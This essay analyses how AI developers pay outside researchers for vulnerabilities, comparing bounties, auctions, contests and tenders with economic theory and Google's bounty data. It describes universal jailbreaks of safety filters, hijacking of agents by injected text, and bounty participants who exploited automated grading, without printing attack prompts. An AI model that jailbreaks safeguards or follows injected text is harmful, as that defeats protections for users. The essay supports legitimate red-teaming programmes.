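# Auctions, fixed bounties and prizes: how to pay outside researchers who find AI vulnerabilities

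## What is being bought, and the ways to pay for it

AI developers pay people outside their own staff to look for flaws in AI systems. The practice comes from software security, where many companies run bug bounty programmes, publishing a list of rewards and paying researchers who report new flaws. AI developers can post prices in the same way, or they can ask researchers to compete on price, raise an offer until somebody accepts it, hold a competition with prizes, or hire a firm for a defined piece of testing. Public institutes that test AI systems face the same choice. The best method depends largely on what the buyer wants, and buyers in this market want different things.

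The basic good is a vulnerability report, which describes a flaw in an AI system with enough evidence for the developer to reproduce it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow somebody to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. This definition is too broad for a single price to suit every flaw it covers.

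### Security flaws, safety flaws and evaluations

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software flaws. For example, a faulty access check might let one customer read another's conversations. An online shop could have the same fault, and engineers would fix it the same way. Developers buy reports of these flaws through their security bounties. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

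A safety flaw is a failure in the model's behavior or in the safeguards around it, and it can exist even when the code runs as intended. The main example is the universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests, whereas a narrow jailbreak depends on the particular question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worries most about universal jailbreaks. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would have to get through many steps and could not check the answers, so they would need a technique that reliably produces detailed answers to nearly every question.

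Anthropic and OpenAI buy reports of safety and security flaws separately. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak and sends technical vulnerabilities to another channel. OpenAI added a safety bounty alongside its security bounty in March 2026, and its staff move reports between the two when necessary (OpenAI, 2026). The type of flaw may not be clear at first. One report in an earlier Anthropic bounty looked like a universal jailbreak until the company traced it to a mistake in how it had deployed the safeguard.

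Payment for safety flaws is also fairly new. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared seven developers in July 2025, only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Google excluded jailbreaks from its rewards, and Meta restricted its bounty to privacy and security. OpenAI has since started paying for jailbreaks in private campaigns.

In an evaluation, the buyer pays for a search and a report on it, whether or not the search finds a flaw. A developer about to release a model wants to know whether a capable team with the right access could break the safeguard in a known number of hours. It is valuable to learn that the team tried and failed, but a bounty pays nothing for that result.

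A bounty can turn up nothing even when the system is vulnerable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in an Anthropic bounty sent about 569,000 queries to one version of the company's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert testers working outside the bounty did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

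So a buyer learns little from an absence of reports without knowing who looked and how hard. In the bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe, Anthropic collected some of this information. It invited 405 people, counted about 183 as active, and estimated their hours from usage logs. It also paid them $50 each time they reported how long they had worked, which bought a small amount of evaluation in addition to the vulnerability reports. The estimate was 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), though the researchers warn that self-reports may have inflated it.

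### Why an AI flaw is hard to specify

A buyer who posts a price or invites bids has to define what counts as a vulnerability. This is easy for a login page, which is flawed if it lets the wrong person in. In 2023 OpenAI excluded safety problems from its bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported. OpenAI partly reversed that decision in its 2026 programme, which pays researchers who show that an outsider's text can hijack an agent (an AI system that acts for its user, for example by browsing or sending mail). The public programme still excludes jailbreaks.

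One difficulty is that the same input can succeed on one run and fail on the next. To deal with this, OpenAI requires a hijacked agent's behaviour to recur at least 50% of the time. The forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls this far too high a burden, since one success can do serious damage. The post treats the threshold as a rule for all safety flaws, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to hijacks and the data theft that goes with them. The objection is reasonable for those cases too. An attack that works 8% of the time will usually fail in a single test, but somebody with 20 independent tries has about an 81% chance of at least one success.

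A practitioner's blog post, tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, proposes that researchers instead document a success rate, typically across 20 or more attempts, and that payment rise with the rate. This seems the better rule for any attack that a person can repeat easily, but it makes triage (the buyer's work of checking, reproducing and ranking reports) considerably slower.

Models also change. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the researcher accessed it, and the researcher's location, since local law may matter. Most of the reporting forms in their survey collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. A report without these details may describe a system that no longer exists. Anthropic avoids this problem until its next update by giving its testers free access to a copy of its latest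 live model, including the safeguards.

The buyer also has to define "broken". Anthropic gave participants in its earlier bounty ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards, and full success required this for all ten questions. None of the 113 reports achieved that, but a different choice of questions could have changed the result, since the hardest was answered successfully in only four reports and the easiest in more than thirty. The highest-scoring participants had also mostly exploited the automatic grading rather than beaten the safeguard, so some of the $95,000 that Anthropic paid out presumably went on weaknesses in its own grading.

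Anthropic's current terms leave the decision to its "sole criteria and discretion". This protects the company against people who meet the wording of a rubric but not its intent. It also means a researcher can spend weeks searching without being sure what the company will accept.

### Five ways to spend $50,000

Suppose a developer has $50,000 to spend on one safeguard, a filter meant to stop its chat model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The developer has already decided what counts as a universal jailbreak of that filter.

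With a fixed bounty, the developer posts a price in advance and pays it for every valid new report of a given severity. If the price is $10,000 and the budget is $50,000, five reports exhaust the budget, and a sixth finder gets nothing unless the developer can raise more. If nobody finds anything, the developer pays nothing and the researchers bear the full loss of their time.

In a procurement auction, sellers compete for one buyer's money and the lowest acceptable price wins. Three researchers who each hold a different working jailbreak might ask $12,000, $18,000 and $30,000, and the developer buys the cheapest. It can pay the winner her own price or the next-lowest one, and the expected cost is the same under the conditions of the revenue equivalence theorem. Researchers again bear the risk of a fruitless search, and the two losers go unpaid even though they found something. The flaws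 they found also remain in the developer's filter. The developer could afford any two of the three reports, but not all of them.

A rising-reward auction is a standing offer that grows with time until someone reports a flaw, then resets. A developer with $50,000 to spend might start at $5,000 and add $1,000 a week. If a report arrives after ten weeks, the developer pays $15,000, resets the offer to $5,000 and has $35,000 left. If no report arrives, the offer reaches $50,000 after 45 weeks and can't rise further. Researchers who find nothing are not paid for their work, as with a bounty. A researcher who finds a flaw early and waits for a larger reward may lose it to someone who reports the flaw first.

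A prize contest pays the first or the best entrants and leaves the others unpaid. The developer could run one for a month, with prizes of $30,000, $15,000 and $5,000 for the three entries that get furthest. Entrants bear most of the risk, since the fourth-best gets nothing for a month's work. But if the developer has promised to award the prizes whatever the quality of the entries, it may pay $50,000 for three poor ones. It can avoid this by paying only for success, as OpenAI did in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which offered $25,000 for the first full success. Contests are common when the flaw is bias. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found five programmes that paid outsiders to look for bias. All five were contests with a time limit, and the published prize pools ran from $7,000 to $24,000.

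In a tender, the developer invites bids for a defined piece of testing and pays the winner whether or not it finds flaws. Three firms might quote $42,000, $48,000 and $60,000 for 200 hours of work and a written account of what they tried. The bidding resembles the procurement auction, except that the researchers there were pricing flaws they had already found, and these firms are pricing work they have yet to do. The developer bears the risk that the search finds nothing, and in exchange it gets an evaluation.

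A buyer can combine these methods. In November 2026 OpenAI both raised its bounties and brought in an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, to help test its infrastructure, as TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reported. None of the AI programmes named so far uses an auction of either kind, so the case for using one has to rest on theory and on evidence from software security.

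### What is scarce about a report

A vulnerability report is non-rival, meaning any number of people can use it without using it up. Most of what people buy at auction, by contrast, goes to one owner, who then uses it up or keeps others out. Once the developer has used a report to repair its filter, the repair protects every user equally, and the developer does not need a second report of the same flaw. A duplicate is therefore worth little, and Kucenko and colleagues note that bounties generally do not pay for rediscovery.

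The same report may be useful to other companies. Longpre and colleagues point out that some flaws affect many developers' systems, and that a company that receives a report does not pass it on by default, so the finder has to approach each developer herself.

Producing a report still uses up money and time. The $10,000 paid to one researcher can't also be paid to another, and she can't spend the same hour testing two companies' filters. Copying a report is also risky, because it is non-rival for attackers too, so secrecy can't be restored after a leak. Telling every affected developer about a finding would do the most good, but each additional reader, even an honest one, adds some chance of a leak.

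### The cost of searching and the price of a finding

A researcher who values her time at $100 an hour and plans to spend 100 hours learning the filter and searching it for flaws has an entry cost of $10,000, which she bears whether or not she finds one. The hours are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues report that the four universal jailbreaks of an earlier Anthropic system took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' own account, and that the only one against its successor took 100.

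Those figures leave out everyone who searched and failed. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the version that Anthropic built for everyday use and found no universal jailbreak. At $100 an hour, that labour would cost $173,600.

She therefore has to multiply the reward, *R*, by her chance of getting it, *p*. If she cares only about the average return, she will start when *pR* ≥ *c*, where *c* is her entry cost. With a one-in-five chance and an entry cost of $10,000, she needs a reward of at least $50,000, which is the developer's whole budget.

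Now suppose she succeeds. The $10,000 is a sunk cost, gone whether or not she sells. The lowest price she will accept today depends only on what another buyer would give her, what publication would do for her reputation, and how much trouble the report would be to write. If these come to $2,000, she will sell for slightly more. A developer that bargains at this stage can get the report very cheaply, but will probably never get another from her.

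In a procurement auction among people who already hold findings, competition pushes the price towards what they will accept now, which may be far below what would have persuaded them to start. By posting a price beforehand, the buyer in effect promises not to take advantage of researchers once they have done the work, and this works only to the extent that researchers believe the promise.

Researchers sometimes accept less than their time is worth. Anthropic's $95,000 comes to about $20 an hour over the estimated 4,720 hours. Perhaps the participants enjoyed the work or wanted the credit, or many of them overrated their chances. A buyer who relies on researchers overrating their chances should expect fewer participants next time.

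### What to settle before choosing

If the developer plans to repair the filter, it wants to find every flaw, so a format that buys only the cheapest ones is a poor fit. One flaw may be enough to decide whether the filter is ready for release.

The developer also needs to know roughly how many people can search. If only two or three researchers can do the work, bidding will do little to lower the price, especially if they know each other. If thousands can try, the developer has to consider the cost of reading what they send.

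A finder with another offer will not sell for less than that offer, so it matters who else would pay. The other buyer could be another developer whose system has the same flaw, or a criminal.

Finally, the developer has to decide how much harm a leak would do. Any number of strangers can look for a flaw that only makes a model use rude language. But if the flaw makes the model give real help with a pathogen, everyone who finds it, paid or unpaid, learns how to get that help.

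## When the choice of format makes no difference

Two auctions with different rules can cost a buyer the same amount on average. Economists call this revenue equivalence because they usually study auctions from the side of the seller, whose average revenue stays the same. Vickrey worked out the early cases in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). Myerson, in *Optimal Auction Design* (1981), and Riley and Samuelson, in *Optimal Auctions* (1981), proved more general versions.

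These papers mostly concern one person selling one object to several bidders. A developer buying vulnerability reports is instead one buyer facing several sellers, so the researcher with the lowest cost takes the place of the bidder with the highest value, and the lowest bid wins. The mathematics is otherwise the same, and Vickrey applied his results to contracts that go to the lowest bidder.

### One report, four researchers

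Suppose four researchers each hold a working report and the developer needs only one. Let *c* now stand for a researcher's cost of selling, the lowest price she would accept with her search already over. Each researcher's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $10,000. She knows her own cost, and it gives her no information about anyone else's.

In a second-price auction, the researchers submit sealed bids, the lowest bidder sells, and the developer pays her the second-lowest bid. Her best plan is to bid exactly her cost. Her bid affects whether she sells but not what she is paid, so bidding higher can only lose her a profitable sale, and bidding lower can only win her a sale at a loss. Suppose four researchers' costs, ranked from lowest to highest, average $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 and $8,000. Because each researcher bids her cost, the developer pays $4,000 on average.

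In a sealed first-price auction, the lowest bidder receives her own bid. If she bids her cost she makes nothing, so she adds a margin. A larger margin means more profit if she wins but a smaller chance of winning. Vickrey found the balance for evenly spread values, and for a researcher with three rivals it is a bid of

*c* + (10,000 − *c*)/4.

A researcher with a cost of $2,000 bids $4,000, and one with a cost of $8,000 bids $8,500. The lowest of the four researchers' costs averages $2,000, and the researcher with that cost adds an average margin of $2,000, so the developer again pays $4,000 on average.

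Bulow and Roberts (1989) explain the match by noting that each bidder in a first-price auction bids what she would expect to be paid under the second-price rule if she won. If a researcher with a cost of $2,000 is the cheapest, her three rivals have costs between $2,000 and $10,000. The lowest of those three costs averages $4,000, so she bids $4,000.

The payments can still differ in any one sale. If the researchers' costs are $1,000, $3,000, $6,000 and $9,000, the developer pays $3,000 under the second-price rule and $3,250 under the first-price rule. If the second researcher's cost is $5,000 instead, the second-price payment rises to $5,000 and the first-price payment stays at $3,250. Vickrey showed that the price varies more under the second-price rule. With four bidders, its standard deviation is $2,000, against about $1,225 under the first-price rule. A developer with a tight budget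 may care about this variation even though the average payment is the same.

### Why the averages agree

The general proof starts from what a researcher could gain by bidding as if her cost were different. Let *q*(*c*) be the chance that a researcher with cost *c* makes the sale, and *U*(*c*) her average profit.

A researcher whose cost is $2,000 could copy the bid of someone whose cost is $2,001. She would sell just as often and receive the same payments, but each sale would cost her a dollar less. If everyone is already bidding as well as they can, copying can't make her better off, so her average profit must already exceed the other researcher's by at least one dollar times the other researcher's chance of selling. The other researcher could also copy her, so the difference is at most one dollar times the first researcher's chance of selling. As the gap between the two costs shrinks, these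 limits converge. Each extra dollar of cost therefore reduces a researcher's average profit by *q*(*c*), the chance of selling at cost *c*.

Now start with the highest-cost researcher and work down, adding up these differences:

*U*(*c*) = *U*(10,000) + ∫ *q*(*z*) d*z*, where the integral runs from *c* to 10,000.

The developer's average payment to a researcher is her profit plus the cost she bears when she sells, or *U*(*c*) + *c* × *q*(*c*).

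Neither formula depends on the bids or the pricing rule, so two formats cost the developer the same on average if they give every researcher the same chance of selling and leave the highest-cost researcher the same profit. The first-price and second-price auctions meet both conditions. In both, the developer buys from the researcher with the lowest cost, and a researcher with the highest cost, $10,000, makes no profit.

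If a researcher's cost is $2,000, the chance that all three rivals have higher costs is 0.8³, or 51.2%. By the formula, her profit averages $1,024 and the developer's payment to her averages $2,048, counting the times she doesn't sell. In the first-price auction, she has a 51.2% chance of receiving $4,000, so her average payment is also $2,048.

Riley and Samuelson point out that their proof never uses the bidding strategy, so it covers some odd auctions. In one example, two bidders pay a fee to enter, the higher bidder gets the object without paying her bid, and the lower bidder forfeits hers. On average, the seller earns exactly as much as in an ordinary auction with the best minimum price.

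### Why a posted price costs a different amount

Posting a fixed price of $4,000 is a worse deal for the developer than running the auction, even though the auction would also cost $4,000 on average. The chance that at least one of the four researchers has a cost below $4,000 is 1 − 0.6⁴, about 87%. The rest of the time, nobody accepts and the developer gets nothing. To be certain of buying, it would have to post $10,000.

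The posted price doesn't contradict the theorem, because it changes who sells. Sometimes no researcher accepts the price, and when several are willing, the first to accept gets the money, even though another might have accepted less.

If the report is worth $10,000 to the developer, the developer gains $6,000 on average from either auction. It can gain slightly more by setting a ceiling on the price. Turning away a researcher whose cost is $9,900 loses the developer at most $100, and a ceiling lowers the price whenever only one researcher's cost is below it. By Myerson's analysis, the best ceiling here is $5,000. Riley and Samuelson found that the best ceiling doesn't depend on the number of bidders.

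| Method | Chance of buying | Average payment, counting failures as $0 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either auction, no ceiling below $10,000 | 100% | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Either auction, $5,000 ceiling | 94% | $3,250 | $6,125 |
| Posted price of $4,000 | 87% | $3,482 | $5,222 |
| Best posted price, about $3,313 | 80% | $2,650 | $5,350 |

The ceiling works only if researchers believe the developer will keep to it. If nobody sells at $5,000, the developer still wants the report and has good reason to hold a second round with a higher limit. Riley and Samuelson show that bidders who expect a second round will act differently in the first, which reduces the gain from the limit.

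Small favours to one side can also break the equivalence. Suppose the developer gets a quote from an outside researcher, then lets a firm it often works with match that quote. The researcher sells only when the firm's cost is above her quote. Lowering the quote wins her too few extra sales to make up for the lower price, so she quotes the $5,000 ceiling. The firm matches whenever it can make a profit, even if her cost is lower. With costs spread as before, the developer gains $3,750 on average, compared with about $4,167 from an ordinary auction between the two with the same ceiling. Riley and Samuelson worked out this case for house sales, where a tenant often has the right to match an outside offer.

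### When the buyer wants every report

So far the developer has needed only one report. Suppose instead that the four researchers have found four different flaws, and the developer wants all four reports, each worth $10,000 to it. One sale no longer prevents another, so the researchers aren't competing.

The developer can now treat each researcher separately. Let *v* be the value of a report, *F*(*p*) the chance that a researcher's cost is at most *p*, and *f*(*p*) the rate at which that chance rises with *p*. If the developer offers *p*, its average gain is (*v* − *p*)*F*(*p*). Raising the offer by a dollar brings in a few more sellers, which adds about *f*(*p*)(*v* − *p*). But the developer also pays the extra dollar to everyone who would have sold anyway, which costs *F*(*p*). The best offer is where these are equal. Provided that the left-hand side below rises with cost, the developer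 should buy whenever

*c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) ≤ *v*.

The term *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) arises because the developer can't see researchers' costs, so to buy from a researcher with cost *c*, it must also pay more to everyone whose cost is lower. If costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000, the term equals *c* and the rule becomes 2*c* ≤ 10,000. The developer therefore posts a price of $5,000 and buys from everyone who accepts. On average it gets two reports for a total of $10,000 and gains $10,000.

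No auction can improve on this. Myerson shows that the gain from any format depends only on which sales take place and how much profit the bidder on the margin keeps. Here, each purchase adds *v* − *c* − *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) to the developer's average gain. If the developer can buy only one report, bids help it find the researcher for whom this amount is largest. But when it can buy them all, it should accept every report for which the amount is positive. The other researchers' bids don't affect that decision, so the developer loses nothing by announcing the price in advance.

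A developer could instead commit to an auction in which it buys the two cheapest reports and pays both sellers the third-lowest bid. Vickrey analyzed auctions like this for several identical objects. Here the third-lowest cost averages $6,000, so the developer pays an average of $12,000 for two reports and gains $8,000. The $5,000 bounty also produces two reports on average, but the developer pays $2,000 less. Buying the reports in two successive auctions would give the same average price as buying them together.

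### Why non-rivalry isn't enough

This result depends on unlimited demand, meaning that the buyer wants every report on offer, can pay for them all, and values each one no less after buying the others. The fact that a report is non-rival does not explain the result.

The two ideas are easy to confuse because they often coincide for a seller. *Competitive Auctions*, by Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues, studies goods such as audio files, which a seller can copy at almost no cost. Since the files are non-rival, the seller can supply everyone who will pay. A developer that buys a vulnerability report can share it with every engineer on its staff, but this doesn't give it a reason to buy a second one.

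A developer that only wants to know whether its filter is ready for release may need just one working jailbreak. The four researchers then have to compete for a single sale, even if their reports could be copied freely. They also have to compete if they all found the same flaw. The developer's budget can limit how many reports it buys, too. If forty researchers had costs like these, a $5,000 bounty would attract about twenty reports and cost $100,000, twice the $50,000 budget from the earlier example.

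A buyer can also have unlimited demand for a rival good. Scrap copper is rival, but a recycling firm that can resell any amount of it at a fixed price should still post a price to its suppliers, for the same reason the developer should.

### When the buyer doesn't know the researchers' costs

The $5,000 bounty is the best choice only if the developer knows how costs are distributed, and a developer running its first programme usually won't. *Optimal Pricing Mechanisms with Unknown Demand* (Segal, 2003) shows that a seller who doesn't know demand can't maximize profit with prices fixed beforehand. It earns more by setting each buyer's price according to what the other buyers' bids reveal about demand. A developer could likewise ask each researcher for her lowest price and base its offer to her on the other researchers' answers. Her own answer can't raise the offer, so she has no reason to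 exaggerate.

This is the main exception to the claim that no auction beats a posted price, but it is easy to get wrong. A simple version offers each researcher the price that would have gained the developer the most from all the others, and Goldberg and colleagues give an example in which it fails badly. Suppose a developer values each report at $10,000. Ten researchers would accept any payment, and ninety want at least $9,000. Paying all hundred $9,000 would gain the developer $100,000.

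When the developer sets the price for one of the ten cheap researchers, it looks at the other ninety-nine and finds that $9,000 is best. For one of the ninety, it finds that a price near zero is best. So it pays the ten cheap researchers $9,000 each, buys nothing from anyone else, and gains only $10,000.

Goldberg and colleagues avoid this by using a random sample of the bids to set the price for everyone else. The profit then stays roughly within a constant factor of what the best fixed price would have earned, whatever the bids are. This guards against very large shortfalls, though the shortfall can still be a lot of money.

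A posted price can also work reasonably well when the seller knows little about buyers' values. In *Parametric Digital Auctions*, Azar and Micali (2012) show that a seller with unlimited copies who knows only the mean and variance of each buyer's value can post prices that guarantee a constant fraction of the best possible revenue for a wide class of distributions. I expect a developer with only four researchers to learn very little about the wider market from their bids, so it may do as well to post a price and adjust it in the next campaign.

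### Do researchers meet the theorem's conditions?

The theorem assumes that bidders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average profit. Their costs must be private, independent and drawn from the same distribution (symmetry). No money may change hands except through the bids. The standard models also fix the number of bidders. In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) checked whether these conditions hold for software vulnerabilities while analyzing a proposal for a rising-reward auction.

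Ozment assumed that testers are risk-neutral because he knew of no evidence that they seek or avoid risk. This is a weak reason, and a freelancer with rent to pay may well prefer a likely $3,000 to a gamble on $5,000. Riley and Samuelson show that risk-averse bidders still bid their true figure in a second-price auction, but accept smaller margins in a first-price auction to improve their chances of winning. If the four researchers valued profit by its square root, for example, each would add to their true figure a seventh of the gap between it and $10,000, instead of a quarter. On average, the first-price auction would then cost the developer about $3,140, while the second-price auction would still cost $4,000.

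Ozment thought testers' costs were private and independent unless the testers colluded, because each tester's cost depends partly on how much work she put into finding the bug. But that work is a sunk cost by the time she bids. What another buyer would pay her matters more, and that amount may be the same for every tester. If a broker offers $6,000 for any working jailbreak of a model, nobody who has one will sell it to the developer for less. Ozment expected the software's producer to become the only important buyer in most cases, since only the producer can repair the flaw. If he is right, these shared outside offers matter less.

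When researchers' costs are correlated, the best format can be very strange. Myerson gives an example with two bidders who each value an object at 10 or 100, and whose values tend to match. The seller makes anyone who claims the low value accept a side bet on the other bidder's value. An honest bidder breaks even on this bet on average, but a liar can expect to lose money, so the seller captures the object's entire value. A developer could design a similar bet in theory, but few researchers would report a flaw if they might end up owing the developer money.

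Ozment thought the revenue equivalence theorem failed because it assumes that all bidders draw their costs from the same distribution. Testers live in different countries, so their cost distributions differ, and he concluded in his conference slides that the auction "is not revenue equivalent". Differences in experience with a particular model could also make researchers' cost distributions differ. In a first-price auction between such researchers, the one with the lowest cost may add a large margin and lose to someone whose cost is higher.

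Which auction is cheaper for the developer depends on the details. Vickrey studied two bidders, one of whom has a value that everybody knows. In the equivalent case where a developer buys from two researchers, everybody knows one researcher's cost, and the other's can be anything from $0 to $10,000. The first-price auction is cheaper if the known cost is below about $5,700, and the second-price auction is cheaper if it is above that.

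When researchers have different cost ranges, the best bounty also differs between them. If some researchers' costs are spread evenly between $4,000 and $10,000, the developer should offer them $7,000, while offering $5,000 to those whose costs start at zero. The developer can't easily do this with a public bounty. Ozment considered it unrealistic to sort testers by cost when anyone can take part anonymously.

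He judged the condition on outside payments to be met, since testers bear the cost of searching but don't pay it to the producer. Some AI programmes fit the condition less neatly. Anthropic, for instance, paid people $50 for reporting hours, whether or not they found anything. Such payments raise the developer's bill, but two auctions can still cost the same if both include them.

The assumption that the number of bidders is fixed and known is much harder to defend. Ozment notes that people first decide whether to take part, and the developer may not know how many are searching. In a first-price auction, researchers need this number to choose their margins. If all four wrongly believed they had only one rival, each would add half the difference between their cost and $10,000, and the developer would pay $6,000 on average. The mistake would make no difference in a second-price auction.

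Attracting one more researcher can also matter more than setting the best price ceiling. A fifth bidder would save the developer about $667 on average, while the best ceiling with four bidders gains it only $125. *Auctions with Entry* (McAfee and McMillan, 1987) finds that when bidders must pay to enter, a seller should not set a minimum price above what the item is worth to him. A developer in the same position should be willing to pay up to the full $10,000, because a lower ceiling would discourage some researchers from entering.

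### Speed, secrecy and searching

Even when every condition holds, the theorem covers only the average payment, so the formats can still differ in timing. Ozment preferred a standing offer partly because a tester can accept it at any moment. In a sealed auction the tester has to wait for a closing date, and in an open auction rivals need time to respond. During that delay the tester might sell the flaw on the black market.

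Formats with the same average payment can also differ in what participants learn. If researchers bid openly against each other, they all learn that others have working jailbreaks, whereas sealed bidding can keep this hidden.

The theorem also assumes that the researchers have already found something. In either auction for a single report, the developer pays the winner $4,000 on average, and the winner's selling cost averages $2,000. Before the four researchers know their selling costs, each can therefore expect a profit of $500. With a $5,000 bounty for every distinct report, each can expect $1,250. A researcher who must first spend $10,000 worth of time on the search would turn down both.

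## Setting a fixed bounty

A developer has to post its bounty before it knows what the search will cost researchers, so it can only make a reasonable guess and correct it later. It sorts flaws into tiers by severity, then estimates what a report in each tier is worth and how many more reports a higher price would bring. It then posts a price and measures the results.

### Tiers and values

All the flaws in a tier earn roughly the same bounty, so they should threaten roughly the same harm. Google's main security bounty sorts flaws by how sensitive the product is and by what the flaw lets an attacker do. A flaw that lets an attacker run code on Google's servers is more dangerous than one that only lets them run it in a victim's browser, and in the top tier of products it earns up to five times as much. A developer can judge a jailbreak by how many forbidden questions it works on and how useful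 the answers are. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale that depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

To value a report, the developer needs to know the size of the potential loss and how much the report reduces the chance of it. If a jailbreak of the biological-weapons filter could lead to a loss of $2 million, and a report lowers the chance of that loss by five percentage points, the report is worth $100,000 minus the cost of the repair.

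The reduction in risk is hard to estimate, partly because the developer's own staff might have found the flaw anyway. If they would have found half of all reported flaws in time, the average report is worth half as much. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's own records to study its security bounties, but does not determine how many of the bugs Google's engineers would have found without help.

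The developer also needs to know how researchers respond to money. The elasticity of supply is the percentage change in the number of reports divided by the percentage change in pay. If a report is worth *v* and the elasticity is *e*, the best posted price from the earlier analysis can be written as

*p* = *v* × *e*/(1 + *e*).

If 1% more pay brings 1% more reports, the developer should offer half of what a report is worth, as with the $5,000 bounty for reports worth $10,000. If 1% more pay brings only 0.25% more reports, the developer should offer a fifth of what a report is worth.

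### Google's 2024 increase

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main security bounty from $31,337 to $101,010. It had barely changed the rewards since 2013, and it left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues examined 957 distinct bugs that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024, leaving out bugs from grants and special events. They compared these with 367 bugs that 199 researchers reported to two other Google bounties where rewards had stayed the same, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software.

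The study uses three measures of a bug's importance. The top tier covers Google's most sensitive domains and flaws with global impact. Severity is how damaging the attack is, whichever product it affects. Google's reviewers label exceptional reports "high merit". A bug can qualify on all three.

The last column below applies the price formula to each elasticity and to the ends of its 95% interval.

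| Type of bug | Increase per month | Estimated jump in July 2024 | Elasticity (95% interval) | Best bounty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.94 | 10.08 (*p* = 0.27) | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) | 17% (8% to 31%) |
| Top tier | 3.00 | 2.34 (*p* = 0.028) | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) | 88% (69% to 97%) |
| High merit | 3.17 | 3.95 (*p* = 0.067) | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) | 57% (26% to 84%) |
| High or critical severity | 5.45 | 6.33 (*p* = 0.42) | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) | 19% (7% to 37%) |

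The total rose from about 35 bugs a month to 48. To test whether the higher rewards caused this, Wang and colleagues fitted one straight line to the monthly counts before the rewards rose and another to the counts after, then measured the gap between the lines in July. For all bugs together, the interval for this gap runs from a fall of 8 a month to a rise of 28, so the higher rewards may have had no effect on the total. A test for a change in slope was also inconclusive. Two separate lines did fit the data better than one (*p* = 0.004), which suggests that something changed around July, but not that the rewards caused the change.

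The evidence is stronger for the top tier, where the jump in July is statistically significant, but the numbers are small. The published shares imply that Google had been receiving about one top-tier bug every three months and received a little over three a month afterwards. The elasticity's interval is so wide because a few more or fewer bugs would change the estimate greatly.

Wang and colleagues think researchers could find more of the valuable bugs but may already be finding nearly all the easy ones. That seems a fair reading of the top-tier and high-merit results, but it fits the severity result poorly, since average pay for serious bugs more than tripled while the number of reports rose by only 55%.

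### How far to trust the elasticities

The elasticities are calculated from average pay, which can change even when the posted rewards do not. In the two comparison bounties, average pay rose by 76% although the posted rewards stayed the same, presumably because researchers sent in a different mix of bugs. Some of the rise in average pay in the main bounty may also have come from a better mix. If so, the elasticities do not measure how researchers respond to a higher reward for the same bug.

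Google also changed its categories when it raised the rewards. The top column of its old table was reserved for applications through which an attacker could take over a Google account. In the new table, that column is based on a list of domains or a judgement of global impact. Reviewers decide which bugs qualify and which reports have high merit. If they became more generous, some of the apparent gain in valuable bugs would come from how reports were labelled.

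A before-and-after comparison can also reflect other events. Wang and colleagues chose 2024 because they knew of no major reward changes at competing companies, and because AI tools for finding bugs became popular later. But Google opened a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, which may have attracted attention. When they removed all cloud bugs, leaving 500 from 266 people, the total no longer rose, though the numbers of top-tier and high-merit bugs still did. This check is also imperfect, because in December Google offered a large grant to some of its best researchers, which drew them away from ordinary bug hunting.

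The comparison bounties provide limited evidence. The number of reports they received rose only from 14.9 to 16.5 a month, with no significant change for any type of bug. However, they cover different software and attract mostly different people. Because there were only three programmes, the researchers treated the comparison as a visual check rather than a formal test.

Six months is also a short time, and serious bugs can take months to find, so the full response may have come later. But top-tier and high-merit reports seemed to decline later in 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier bugs. A developer may therefore not get the same response after the first six months.

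### Who found the extra bugs

Wang and colleagues separated researchers who had taken part before the increase from those who sent their first report afterwards. The veterans accounted for much of the gain in top-tier and high-merit bugs, which suggests that the higher rewards led them to pursue harder targets. The share of bugs in the middle tier fell by about half.

The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Few had moved over from Google's other bounties. They may have come from other companies' programmes, or the higher rewards may have persuaded them to work harder. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

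Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are incidental researchers, who come across a bug while using a product and need only enough money to make writing it up worthwhile, and that a smaller number are professionals, who compare rewards when planning their work. A universal jailbreak of a strong safeguard takes too long for many people to find by accident, so I expect a bounty for one to depend mainly on professionals. If so, the top-tier result may be a better guide than the result for all bugs, though it is still evidence about software bugs, not AI vulnerabilities.

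### What an extra report cost

Google paid an estimated $17,100 for each additional bug after the increase, based on averages from Wang and colleagues, who don't calculate this figure themselves. Before the increase, Google received 9.88 bugs of high or critical severity a month and paid an average of $2,292 for each, or about $22,600 in total. Afterwards it received 15.33 a month at an average of $7,558, or about $115,900 in total. It therefore spent about $93,200 more each month for 5.45 more bugs.

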